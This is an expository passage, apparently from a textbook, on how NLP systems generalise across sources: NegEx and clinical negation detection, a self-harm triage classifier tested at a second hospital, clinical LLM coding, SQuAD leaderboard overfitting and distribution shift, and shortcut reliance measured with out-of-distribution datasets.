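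Perspective's errors may persist in language models even after the tool is no longer used. Google and DeepMind have reported using it to remove toxic text from training data, and such filtering removes a disproportionate amount of AAE and of writing by and about gay and transgender people. Researchers then often used Perspective again to measure how toxic the resulting models were. A model trained on little AAE could get a better score just because it rarely produced any.

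## Reading hospital notes: systems tuned to one institution

A system that fits its first source of text too closely can fail at a new institution, even when annotators had all the context they needed and agreed on the labels. Hospitals differ in their abbreviations, forms and mix of patients. Privacy rules limit the notes that developers can share, so developers train many systems on notes from only one or two hospitals.

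Negation is one of the simplest things a program must get right in a hospital note. Doctors record symptoms they looked for and did not find, so a program that searches for "wheezing" will also find patients with "no wheezing". Weng, Liu and Chen (2023), in *Deep Learning Approach for Negation and Speculation Detection*, examined 6,000 radiology reports from a Taiwanese hospital group and found that about 39% of the mentions of important keywords, such as "fracture" and "tumor", were in statements that ruled the problem out or otherwise did not concern an abnormal finding.

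### How NegEx finds a negation

The best-known program for this task is NegEx, a set of rules that Chapman and colleagues published in 2001. Skeppstedt (2011), in *Negation detection in Swedish clinical text*, describes how it works:

1. Another program marks a disease or finding. In "Extremities showed no cyanoses", it marks "cyanoses" (bluish skin).
2. NegEx looks for phrases from three lists. Phrases such as "no signs of" negate what follows them, and phrases such as "unlikely" negate what comes before. The third list holds phrases such as "not certain if", which resemble negations but do not rule anything out.
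3. If the finding is within six words of a negating phrase, on the correct side, NegEx marks it as negated. Here "cyanoses" comes directly after "no", so the patient does not have it.

The six-word window is crude. In "No fever or cough but wheezing at night", "wheezing" is the fifth word after "no", so the original rules would mark it as absent. A later version of the rules cuts the window short at any conjunction on a list. In NegEx's successor, ConText, a negating phrase applies up to the end of the sentence unless a terminating word comes first, as *ContextD* explains.

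Chapman's team tested NegEx on discharge-summary sentences containing a negating phrase and measured 84.5% precision and 82.4% recall. Three phrases, "no", "without" and "no evidence of", accounted for 82% of the negations it correctly identified. Wu, Miller and colleagues (2014), in *Negation's Not Solved*, list seven systems for clinical negation with published F1 scores between 80% and 95%. They suggest that these systems do well because doctors write notes to tell others about a patient's health and so use a limited range of negations. Many people in the field considered the problem solved.

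Skeppstedt cites a test on pathology reports in which NegEx's precision ranged from 19% to 84%, depending on the section of the report. Skeppstedt's Swedish translation of NegEx's rules had about the same recall as the English version, but its precision was only 75%. One cause was the word "icke" ("non-"), which occurs in names such as "icke allergisk astma" (non-allergic asthma), a condition that the patient does have.

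### Four collections and their conflicting guidelines

Wu and colleagues tested negation programs on four collections of medical text in which annotators had marked medical terms and whether each was negated.

| Collection | Text | Negated terms, training part | Negated terms, test part |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHARP | Radiology notes on arterial disease, breast cancer notes | 8.7% | 4.2% |
| i2b2 | Mostly discharge summaries, from three institutions | 21.2% | 19.5% |
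| MiPACQ | Online medical articles, doctors' questions, colon cancer notes | 7.2% | 9.2% |
| NegEx Test Set | Selected sentences from six kinds of report at one Pittsburgh medical centre | none | 20.7% |

The shares differ partly because the annotators marked different things. In i2b2 and the NegEx Test Set, they marked only medical problems and findings. In the other two, they also marked body parts, drugs and procedures, which writers seldom negate.

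The guidelines also differ on what counts as a negation. "Afebrile" means "without fever". The i2b2 annotators marked it as an absent problem, because that is what the doctor meant. The other three projects required a separate negating word such as "no", so their annotators did not mark "afebrile" as negated. In one part of i2b2, 299 of the 3,609 negated terms (8.3%) have a built-in negation, and 124 of those are "afebrile". No program can label "afebrile" correctly under both rules. Doctors mean the same thing by the word in every collection, so this change in p(y|x) comes from the annotation guidelines.

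Wu and colleagues compared unmodified NegEx rules with a classifier that learns from nearby words, a list of negating phrases and the grammar of the sentence. These are the F1 scores:

| Program | SHARP | i2b2 | MiPACQ | NegEx Test Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegEx rules | 62.3% | 82.1% | 71.3% | 95.3% |
| Classifier trained on one other collection (lowest to highest) | 58.6–74.7% | 80.7–82.6% | 61.2–71.9% | 59.3–95.4% |
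| Trained on all three other collections | 79.0% | 83.9% | 69.1% | 69.9% |
| Trained on the same collection | 93.5% | 93.6% | 73.6% | – |
| Trained on all four | 89.7% | 92.6% | 75.3% | – |
| Trained on all four, with domain adaptation | 97.9% | 93.9% | 73.9% | – |

(The NegEx Test Set has no separate training part, so its last three cells are empty.)

The rules scored highest on text from the Pittsburgh centre where Chapman's team had developed them, and 33 points lower on SHARP. Training classifiers on other collections gave erratic results, and adding more data from elsewhere could make them worse. A classifier trained on i2b2 alone scored 95.4% on the NegEx Test Set, but one trained on i2b2, SHARP and MiPACQ together scored only 69.9%.

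Training on labeled text from the same collection raised the scores on SHARP and i2b2 to about 93%. It did little for MiPACQ, perhaps because such training helps less when a collection mixes very different kinds of text, and MiPACQ mixes three.

Domain adaptation is the general name for methods that adjust a system to a new domain. Wu and colleagues used a simple one, which gives the classifier two copies of every clue. One copy is active in all collections and the other only in the collection that the example comes from. The total weight of a clue in collection d is then

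weight in d = shared weight + extra weight for d

For example, separate weights let the classifier rely on the word "denies", as in "patient denies chest pain", in i2b2 and nearly ignore it in SHARP. Its presence among the ten words before a term ranks 22nd among the clues in i2b2 but 1,195th in SHARP, where radiology reports don't record conversations with patients.

The method had the highest score on SHARP and i2b2, but its lead over training on the same collection alone was not statistically significant. SHARP's test set has only 48 negated terms, so a few answers could account for the gap. The method also requires labelled examples from the target collection, so a hospital that has none cannot use it.

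### Optimising and generalising

Wu and colleagues conclude that negation detection is easy to optimise for one collection of notes but hard to generalise to others. Developers can tune a program to a collection by rewriting its rules or labelling local examples, and most of the high published scores came from programs tuned this way. Those scores do not measure how well the same program would work elsewhere without further tuning.

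As the classifier learned from more i2b2 training data, its score on i2b2's own test kept improving and was still rising when it had used all of the data. Its scores on SHARP and MiPACQ levelled off after about a fifth of the data, so the rest mainly helped it with i2b2.

We cannot tell from these results which losses came from misread sentences and which came from conflicting annotation guidelines, because nobody had annotated the same text under two sets of guidelines. Wu and colleagues found that neither the length of the terms nor their medical category fully explained the losses.

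Neural models still needed local tuning. Weng and colleagues tested NegBERT, a BERT-based negation program trained on a collection of reviews, on the Taiwanese radiology reports. Its F1 rose from 39% to 98% after they retrained it on local reports. Some of that gain came from learning the team's labeling rules, which count a speculative remark as negated only if it has nothing to do with an abnormal finding.

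NegEx started higher, at 89%, but tuning its rules raised its score only to 92%. It missed the negation in "1.No evidence of tumor" because there was no space before "No", and it treated "No improvement of the tumor" as meaning there was no tumour. The local radiologists also used symbols and abbreviations, such as "Metastasis (−)", which made up 14% of the statements Weng and colleagues marked.

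### Self-harm in emergency triage notes

Sorting whole notes depends on many more local habits than detecting negation does. Rozova, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection*, tested a system that reads triage notes, the short texts that nurses write when patients arrive at an emergency department. Health authorities want to know how many of these patients have harmed themselves, but in studies from Canada and Australia, the diagnosis codes in emergency records captured fewer than 40% of cases.

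The system comes from the Royal Melbourne Hospital, where the notes are hasty and full of abbreviations. Its first stage, called normalisation, cleans up the text:

1. It converts everything to lower case and expands common shorthand, so that "L)" becomes "left".
2. It splits joined items, so that "20x5mg" becomes "20 x 5 mg".
3. It corrects spelling with a fixed dictionary of 43,909 misspellings found in the Melbourne notes.
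4. It replaces short names for drugs, such as "diaz" for diazepam.
5. It deletes items without letters, such as a temperature.

The second stage is a classifier that uses single words and runs of two or three words. It gives a phrase more weight if it is frequent in the note but rare in other notes. Rozova and colleagues kept the 1,931 phrases that best predicted the label and used them to train three models built from decision trees. The system averages the three outputs to get a probability of self-harm and flags the note if the probability is above 0.32. They chose this threshold because it gave the best F1 on the Melbourne training notes, and kept it fixed in every later test.

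The system learned from 319,288 notes written at a Melbourne hospital between 2012 and 2017. Rozova and colleagues then tested it on other notes from those years, on later notes from the same hospital (temporal validation) and on notes from Latrobe Regional Hospital, about 150 km away (external validation). Trained annotators had labelled all the notes from both hospitals under the same definitions, with a kappa of 0.91 for self-harm. They counted only current episodes, excluding notes that mentioned only a history of self-harm.

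| | Melbourne, 2012–2017 | Melbourne, 2018–2021 | Latrobe, 2012–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes tested | 79,823 | 329,655 | 316,877 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Precision | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Recall | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| AUC | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The system continued to perform well over four more years in Melbourne but performed less well at Latrobe. The AUC, the ranking measure from the tests of toxicity classifiers, does not show this difference, because most other notes are about problems such as chest pain that are easy to tell apart from self-harm.

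### Why the system did worse at Latrobe

Rozova and colleagues first checked whether the cleaning stage had failed to handle another hospital's spelling and shorthand, and found that it had not. After cleaning, about 75% of the distinct words in the Latrobe notes also occurred in the Melbourne training notes, about the same share as for the later Melbourne notes.

Latrobe's notes used familiar words, but at different frequencies from Melbourne's. In all 40 quarters of the Latrobe data, "Panadol" (a brand of paracetamol) and "etoh" (alcohol) were among the words whose use differed most from Melbourne's. The classifier's reliance on "taken", "took" and "mg" also changed more than its reliance on most other words. Rozova and colleagues infer that self-harm at Latrobe more often involves swallowing medication, and that patients there with other complaints also mention medication more often. If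 so, words such as "taken" would not be the same evidence of self-harm at Latrobe as in Melbourne.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The annotators had not recorded the method of self-harm, so nobody had counted poisonings and injuries. The Latrobe notes are longer, averaging 277 characters against 130, which could change word frequencies too.

Some of the system's errors could happen at any hospital. One patient had a history of self-harm, an old wound and, according to the nurse, "no new lacerations". The system gave a 0.99 probability of current self-harm because it detected the psychiatric terms but did not correctly process the negation "no new". Another note described a real case of self-harm but contained the misspellings "polupharmacy" and "agtiated". Neither was in the fixed dictionary, and the system gave a probability of 0.0012.

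### Counting cases and flagging patients

Rozova and colleagues wanted the system both to count cases in the population and to flag individual patients. A count can be right even when many individual answers are wrong, because a false alarm cancels out a missed case. Precision and recall have the same numerator, the number of correct flags, so dividing one by the other gives

flagged notes / true cases = recall / precision

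In the first Melbourne test, this ratio was 0.79/0.79, or 1.00, so the system flagged about as many notes as there were cases. The ratio was 0.99 for the later Melbourne notes and 1.03 at Latrobe, where the ten-year total was therefore only about 3% too high.

A surveillance system also has to track changes over time, which the fixed threshold makes difficult. At Latrobe, precision dropped from early 2017 to early 2019 and then recovered. Recall was mostly low until mid-2015 and declined again from the second half of 2020. Errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out in the ten-year total but would not cancel within a single quarter. If recall fell to 0.65 in one quarter while precision was 0.75, the count would be 13% too low, and officials might conclude that self-harm had decreased. The case for using the system to count is therefore much stronger in Melbourne, where precision and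 recall stayed fairly steady.

A new threshold could restore the balance between false alarms and missed cases, but someone would have to label recent local notes to choose it. Changing the threshold would not fix the underlying loss at Latrobe, because the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers every possible threshold, fell from 0.84 to 0.78.

The errors do not cancel out for individual patients. At Latrobe, the system missed 27% of the patients who had harmed themselves, and 29% of the patients it flagged had not harmed themselves. Even in the first Melbourne test, 53 of the 227 false alarms were patients with suicidal thoughts but no current self-harm. Rozova and colleagues say that clinical use would require a more accurate system and then a trial. Staff could still use the current system to narrow a search, because it gives fewer than 3% of notes a probability of self-harm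 above 0.1.

### Other transfers between hospitals

Sumsion, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure*, had more success with records from two large hospitals in Boston. Their best model was a logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of diagnosis codes, prescribed drugs, and counts of phrases about congestive heart failure (CHF), such as "with CHF", "no CHF" and "CHF father". Its AUC was 0.968 when they trained it on data from both hospitals, also 0.968 when they trained it at Beth Israel Deaconess and tested it at Massachusetts General, and 0.927 in the other direction.

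The task probably helped, because doctors at both hospitals refer to heart failure by the same few names and the system only had to decide whether the note affirmed the diagnosis. Unusual wording still caused errors. In "I do not feel like this is consistent with congestive heart failure", for example, the diagnosis begins seven words after "not", just outside NegEx's original window.

Sumsion and colleagues estimate that the model would make errors on 1.6% of ordinary records, but this figure is too low. They divided patients into four groups by diagnosis codes and drugs, and the weights they gave the groups add up to only 0.21 instead of 1. Weighting the same error rates by each group's actual share of their random sample gives about 8.5%.

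Two hospitals in the same city can also differ a great deal. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Application of the Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers Model*, trained a BERT model to assign injury codes at Daping Hospital in Chongqing, China. Its accuracy was 90% on 2,389 later records from Daping and 71% on 244 records from the Chongqing Emergency Center, so the error rate nearly tripled. Tang and colleagues nevertheless describe its ability to generalise as high. Traffic crashes caused 17% of the injuries in the Daping test records and 44% of those in the Emergency Center records. The model also chose among more than 300 codes, which leaves more room for local differences than a yes-or-no question about heart failure.

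### Language models at a second hospital

Recent tests of large language models show a similar spread of results. In *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned BioMistral-7B, an open medical model, to assign diagnosis codes at a hospital in Kaohsiung, Taiwan. Its F1 was 0.78 on held-out records from the same hospital. They also tested it without retraining at a hospital in Taitung, and their abstract describes its performance at the two hospitals as consistent. Taitung was a more demanding test because its discharge summaries contained operation notes and pathology reports much less often, although both hospitals divide their summaries into standard sections.

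In *Improving drug identification in overdose death surveillance*, two small language models found drug names in overdose death records almost as well on outside data, with F1 falling from 0.984 to 0.968 and from 0.994 to 0.959. A drug usually has the same name everywhere, which probably helped. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) also reports results comparable to those of expert annotators across several institutions and languages, particularly for well-defined questions. Five of its six tasks used pathology reports, so it is weaker evidence about other kinds of notes.

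A model can score lower at a second site even if it was not tuned to the first. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* sorted patients' online questions into eight types. A model trained on one Chinese platform fell from an F1 of 0.68 to 0.58 on another. Two language models that were not trained on either platform's labels fell by about 20 points. They could not have overfitted to those labels, so the second platform's questions were probably harder for them, or its labels were less consistent with how they applied the categories.

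Good average results can also hide a serious failure. *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients* found that language models generally performed well on notes from different groups of patients. But Llama 3.3 70B found every case of suicidal ideation in one set of notes and only 80% in another.

Tests that combine results from different hospitals cannot reveal such differences. *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 models on labelling 380 notes from two US institutions for 29 conditions. The best F1, about 72%, covers both institutions together and came from models that are now a few generations old. Because a medical student labelled one institution's notes and a radiology resident the other's, separate scores would have mixed differences between the hospitals with differences between the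 annotators.

### What a local test costs

Rozova and colleagues also trained new models on Latrobe notes alone, adding one year at a time, and needed all six years from 2012 to 2017 to reach an area under the curve of 0.85. They estimate that labelling and checking 1,000 triage notes takes up to 20 hours, and they put the total at 6,320 hours, but that total corresponds to all ten years of Latrobe notes. Six years would take about 3,800 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work for one person. Adding the same notes to the Melbourne training data gave only 0.81 in cross-validation, so pooling again did not clearly help.

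Testing the existing system is cheaper, though the cost depends on what the hospital wants to know. These estimates use Latrobe's average number of notes and the system's average performance there:

| Aim | Notes to label | Hours, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Measure precision for one quarter | 140 | 3 |
| Measure recall for one quarter | 7,900 | 160 |
| Retrain on six years of local notes | 190,000 | 3,800 |

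Precision is easy to measure because annotators need to read only the flagged notes. To measure recall, they must also find the cases the system missed, which are scattered among thousands of unflagged notes. Even then, the recall figure for a quarter would have a margin of error of about 8 points either way, because a quarter has only about 135 true cases. A hospital that checks only the flagged notes would not notice a decline in recall like the one at Latrobe after 2020.

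Comparing a hospital's word frequencies with those in the training notes requires no labels, and at Latrobe it would have given a warning from the start. But word use in Melbourne also changed sharply in early 2020, when the pandemic began, and recall there dipped only briefly. A hospital can use this comparison to decide when to label a new sample, but not to estimate the error rate.

Even a very large test at one outside hospital is little evidence of how well a tool will work at the next. The 95% confidence interval for the area under the curve at Latrobe runs only from 0.77 to 0.79, because the test used 316,877 notes. But that interval covers only the uncertainty about Latrobe. More notes from Latrobe wouldn't show how much the score varies between hospitals, because the study tested only one outside hospital. The tool already supports the monitoring system for the state of Victoria,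 which includes Latrobe and seven other hospitals. A hospital that has not yet tested the tool would need its own labelled sample, and probably another after a major change to its records system, such as the one Latrobe made in 2019.

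## Answering questions about a passage: repeated testing and new kinds of text

The hospital systems fitted their training text too closely. Researchers can also fit a test set too closely without training on it, by spending years keeping whichever designs score best on the same questions. Some of the best evidence on this kind of overfitting comes from systems that answer questions about a passage.

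### The SQuAD task and its leaderboard

Crowd workers wrote more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages for the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*; Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). Each answer is a run of words in the passage, so a system only has to find where the answer starts and ends. In a passage from a later test set, a man compares his large family with Robert F. Kennedy's. The question is how many kids Kennedy had, and the reference answer is "11".

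SQuAD has two measures. Exact match counts an answer as right only if it is identical to one of the gold answers, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit by combining precision and recall over words. If the gold answer is "11" and a system answers "11 kids", its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1, so it scores 0.67 on F1 and 0 on exact match. A system's F1 is the average over all questions.

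The first model by Rajpurkar and colleagues had an F1 of 51.0%, compared with 86.8% for people. By 2020 the XLNet model had reached 95.1%. Developers never saw the 9,533 test questions. They submitted their programs, and a public leaderboard listed the scores. They could also test ideas as often as they liked on 10,570 development questions, which came with answers.

### How far repeated testing can inflate a score

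Every test score contains some luck, because another sample of similar questions would have given a slightly different result. If researchers test many models and pick the highest score, they tend to pick a lucky one. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard limit on this effect for models that nobody chose by looking at the test. The chance that one such model's score on n questions is more than ε away from its true score is at most 2exp(−2ε²n). For k models, the chance that at least one of them is that far off is at most k times as large. Setting this equal to an allowed chance of failure d and solving for ε gives

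ε = √( ln(2k/d) / (2n) )

With 10,000 questions and a 5% chance of failure, the limits are:

| Number of models | Largest error in any score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 points |
| 1,000 | 2.3 points |
| 1,000,000 | 3.0 points |

The limit grows very slowly because it depends on the logarithm of k. (It assumes independent questions. SQuAD's test questions come from only 46 articles, so the real limit is probably somewhat higher.)

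The formula no longer applies once researchers use earlier scores to decide what to submit next, because each score reveals a little about the hidden answers. Blum and Hardt describe an extreme way to exploit this on a test of yes-or-no questions:

1. Submit 1,000 lists of random answers to 10,000 questions.
2. Keep the lists that scored above 50%. Each of them matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance.
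3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept lists gave.

By a normal approximation, the final list scores about 57%, although its author knows nothing about the subject and would get 50% on new questions. The inflation of about 7 points is three times the limit for 1,000 models fixed in advance. It grows with √(k/n), while that limit grows with √(ln k / n).

Nobody built SQuAD models this way, but researchers did copy and refine whatever had scored well. Under the theory, part of the progress on the leaderboard could therefore have been adaptive overfitting.

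### New questions from the same source

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, tested this by collecting new questions. They split the difference between a model's old and new scores into three parts. In the version below, a "true" score is the one the model would get on unlimited questions of that kind:

old score − new score = (old score − true old score) + (true old score − true new score) + (true new score − new score)

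The first bracket contains any adaptive overfitting, the second is the effect of distribution shift, and the third is random variation from drawing the new questions. The third is small, because the margin of error on the new Wikipedia test averaged 0.6 points either way. If the new questions are similar in kind to the old ones, the second bracket is also close to zero, and any large drop must come from the first.

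The team therefore copied the original procedure as closely as it could. It drew 48 unused articles from the same list of 10,000 Wikipedia articles, used their text as it stood around June 2016, when SQuAD came out, and matched the original passage lengths. Crowd workers used the same interface and instructions, for the same pay, adjusted for inflation. The team then repeated the procedure with New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products, and ran more than 100 models from the leaderboard on all four sets. Some of the researchers also answered about 1,000 questions from each set, after practising on 500 training questions.

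| Source of the passages | New questions | Average change in models' F1 | Average change in models' exact match | Change in people's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 7,938 | −1.5 | −4.6 | −2.7 |
| New York Times | 10,065 | −3.8 | −5.75 | −0.1 |
| Reddit | 9,803 | −14.0 | −20.0 | −2.9 |
| Amazon | 9,885 | −17.4 | −24.8 | −3.0 |

The models' scores fell very little on new Wikipedia questions. XLNet lost 2.7 points, and an older model, AllenNLP BiDAF, lost 0.7. If adaptive overfitting had driven the progress, the newest models should have lost far more than the old ones, since their developers had seen the most earlier scores. People also lost 2.7 points, though nobody had selected them by their SQuAD scores, so the new questions were probably a little harder or their gold labels a little worse. When the researchers removed faulty questions and answers from the new set, the models' scores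 rose by 0.86 points on average.

Scores on the public development questions also closely matched those on the hidden test, except for three models whose developers had trained them directly on the development questions.

### Why reuse did so little harm

Other studies have found results similar to Miller and colleagues'. Liu and Ritter found no clear sign of adaptive overfitting on CoNLL-2003, and *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little evidence of it in more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle. Participants in those competitions used a public ranking to guide their work for months, but the winners were chosen by their scores on a separate test set that was used only once.

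One explanation, proposed in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), is that competing models make largely the same predictions. Among a thousand models that fail on almost the same questions, there are far fewer chances for one to score well by luck than among a thousand independent models. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) adds that overfitting is harder when each item has many possible labels. That may help SQuAD, where any of the many runs of words in a passage could be the answer. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers' habits matter too. A researcher who only checks whether a new model clearly beats the previous best learns little about the hidden answers from each attempt.

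In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured how much researchers gain by breaking the rule against choosing a model's settings on the test itself. They trained 36,000 models on five tasks, three of them text tasks. For each type of model, they tried 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and compared the combination that scored best on separate validation data with the one that scored best on the test. Choosing on the test gave a real advantage on every task, but it was usually smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. On the paraphrase task, the advantage slightly exceeded that variation for four of the eight models. Rankings hardly changed when every model's settings were chosen on the test.

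This result is reassuring about choosing settings, but it is weaker evidence about years of competition. The researchers chose the 30 combinations at random, so no earlier test score influenced which ones they tried. The formula for models fixed in advance covers that case, while Blum and Hardt warn about models influenced by earlier test scores.

### Newspapers, posts and reviews

If Miller and colleagues had collected only the Amazon questions, the drop of 17.4 points could have meant that the models had overfitted to the old test, that reviews were harder for them, or both. Based on the new Wikipedia set, which serves as a control, adaptive overfitting and any small differences in procedure together account for about 1.5 points. The change of text accounts for the rest of the drop, which is roughly 2 points on the New York Times, 12 on Reddit and 16 on Amazon.

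The models' drop on reviews can't be explained simply by the reviews being vaguer, because people would then have lost about as much, and they lost only 3 points. Those people were researchers who knew the task well, so ordinary readers might have done worse, but the researchers answered under the same rules as the models.

Nobody has fully explained the drops. Miller and colleagues checked whether the new sets contained more of the kinds of question that models answer poorly. They calculated each model's F1 on each kind of answer in the original data, then averaged those figures using the proportions in the new set. For example, a model that scores 100 on noun phrases and 75 on places averages 87.5 if the two are equally common, but 82.5 if 70% of the answers are places. For Reddit, this method predicted a loss of 2 to 3 points, but the models lost 14. The grammatical distance between question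 and answer predicted a loss of 1.9 points, and the type of reasoning required predicted almost none. Removing faulty questions from the Amazon set didn't raise scores either. The models were therefore doing worse on reviews and posts even on familiar kinds of question.

XLNet's results on the New York Times show why more than one measure is useful. It lost nearly 10 points of F1 but 40 points of exact match. Many of its answers must have overlapped with the right one but started or ended at the wrong word. A closely related model did not have this problem, and correcting for unusual punctuation characters did not remove it.

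### Predicting a new score from an old one

The drops were large but regular. When Miller and colleagues plotted each model's old score against its new one, the points lay close to a straight line. On average, a model that scored one point higher on SQuAD scored about 1.36 points higher on Amazon reviews, and the line accounted for 89% of the variation in models' Amazon scores. The slopes were 0.92 for Wikipedia, 1.02 for the New York Times and 1.19 for Reddit.

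A line like this lets a developer estimate the score of a model that nobody has yet tested on reviews. AllenNLP BiDAF scored 77.2 on SQuAD and 56.2 on Amazon, and another older model, BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo, scored 85.9 and 69.2. These are the predictions from a line through those two models:

| Model | SQuAD F1 | Predicted Amazon F1 | Actual Amazon F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 79.4 | 80.8 |
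| XLNet | 95.1 | 82.9 | 81.7 |

The predictions are good, but making them required some labelled reviews. No one could have predicted from BERT's SQuAD score of 92.7 alone that it would score 81 on reviews and about 91 on newspaper articles. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the same pattern in image recognition, where models keep their ranking from one dataset to another even though their scores change.

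A straight line cannot continue forever, since no score can exceed 100. The fit improves if researchers first convert each score x to Φ⁻¹(x), the point on a standard bell curve with a share x of the area to its left. On this scale, going from 90 to 95 is as large a step as going from 50 to 64. The line then accounts for 94% of the variation in scores on Amazon.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) tries to estimate accuracy on new data without labels for that data. The method measures how often pairs of models give the same answer, first on familiar data and then on new data. In image recognition, whenever accuracy on new data had a close linear relationship with accuracy on familiar data, agreement between models followed nearly the same line, so researchers could estimate the slope from unlabelled images. When the linear fit for accuracy was poor, the fit for agreement was too, so researchers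 could tell when the estimate might be unreliable. But *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that the method would systematically overestimate performance where models had learned spurious correlations, which is where a warning matters most.

### Where the relation breaks

The models on the SQuAD leaderboard had all learned from the same training questions. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, compared over 350 models on SQuAD and 15 other question-answering datasets. They found that the relation between a model's SQuAD score and its scores on the other datasets depends on how it learned the task. This relation was the same for fully fine-tuned models of different designs. Models that received only a prompt, with or without a few examples, did better on the other datasets than fully fine-tuned models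 with the same SQuAD score. The best model on SQuAD was fine-tuned and beat the best model with examples in its prompt by more than 10 points there, but the two did about equally well on the other datasets. Some GPT models became less robust relative to their SQuAD score when the number of fine-tuning examples rose from 16 to 1,024.

Models that are more accurate on familiar text can even be less accurate on new text. For example, models might answer a share r of questions with a shortcut and read the passage properly for the rest. The shortcut would be right 95% of the time on familiar text and 40% on new text, while proper reading would be right 85% of the time on familiar text and 80% on new text.

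| Share answered by shortcut | Familiar text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 87% | 72% |
| 80% | 93% | 48% |

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found real cases where models with better in-domain scores did worse on new text. One group's earlier results had shown this inverse pattern on three tests of sentence inference, but the usual positive one on question answering. Teney and colleagues attribute the difference to the severity of the shift, because the inference tests targeted known shortcuts and the question sets did not. Cases like the hundred copies of BERT, which scored almost the same in-domain but very differently on HANS, fall between these two patterns.

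They also explain why others had missed the inverse pattern. In their main example, images of tissue, the pattern appeared when they compared versions of one model from different stages of training. It disappeared when they followed earlier studies in keeping only the final versions and plotting models with different starting points together. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) had already reported that the relation was weaker for these images, though strong for many others.

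Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data, together with features irrelevant to the task, can also be enough to make the relation between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy negative. Incomplete or careless annotation could therefore make an in-domain score both inaccurate and a misleading guide to performance on other text.

### Whether a second dataset reveals shortcuts

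Researchers often test a SQuAD model on another question dataset and treat a high score as evidence that the model does not depend on shortcuts. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, checked this assumption with ten models trained on SQuAD, five of them among the most downloaded for the task. They measured how much each model relied on five known shortcuts:

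- choosing words close to the question's words in the passage
- choosing the first name of the right type, such as the first person for a "who" question
- choosing an answer that shares a rare word with the question
- choosing an answer that shares any word with the question
- choosing an answer of a typical length

For each shortcut, they divided SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut can solve and those it cannot. A model's reliance on the shortcut is the relative drop in its accuracy from the first group to the second. A model that gets 90% of the first group right and 81% of the second has a reliance of (90 − 81)/90, or 10%.

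They then ranked the models by average reliance and by exact match on each dataset, and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ. This is the share of model pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings, minus the share that appear in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0. The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which the team trained one type of model, RoBERTa-Large, on each dataset in turn.

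| Dataset | Agreement with the ranking by shortcut reliance (τ) | Shortcut reliance after training on it |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.87 | 15.28% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.78 | 2.79% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.09% |
| SQuAD (in-domain) | 0.70 | 3.17% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.21% |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 3.22% |

Ranking ten models by their SQuAD validation scores put about 38 of the 45 pairs of models in the same order as ranking them by their reliance on shortcuts. Ranking them by their Natural Questions scores matched only about 25 pairs, hardly more than chance. T5-Large scored highest on Natural Questions with an average reliance of 4.65%, although ELECTRA-Large's was only 3.61%. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that the format of the passages is responsible. SearchQA passages contain markers between sections and Natural Questions passages contain references within the text, so these tests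 may mostly measure how well a model handles unfamiliar layout.

The last column shows why a model that scores well on another dataset may still rely on shortcuts. Models trained on the other datasets also relied on SQuAD's shortcuts, and those trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA did so about five times as much as the one trained on SQuAD. If a shortcut works on both datasets, a model can use it on the second without its score dropping. Yet TriviaQA was also the best dataset for ranking models by how much they relied on shortcuts, so a dataset can be useful for testing even if models trained on it learn shortcuts.

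Some of this evidence is weak. With ten models, two unrelated rankings would give a τ of at least 0.25 in either direction about a third of the time. The differences among the values from 0.70 to 0.87 are therefore too small to interpret, though the gap between those values and 0.09 is harder to dismiss. Nine of the ten models had an average reliance between 3.6% and 5.2%, so small changes could reorder them. The comparison also favours SQuAD, because the team used the same validation questions to measure both reliance and the in-domain score.

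The measure of reliance has the same weakness as the split of SNLI into easy and hard items, since questions that a shortcut cannot solve may be harder for other reasons. Answer length produced the largest drop for all ten models, but if the questions where that shortcut fails have longer answers, exact match scores would be lower there anyway because there are more words to get wrong. For the same reason, the high figures for TriviaQA and SearchQA may partly reflect how models trained on those datasets struggle with SQuAD's harder questions. Štefánik and colleagues began with seven shortcuts from earlier research and kept the five that affected most of their models, so their results do not cover shortcuts that nobody has described.

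### Choosing a second dataset

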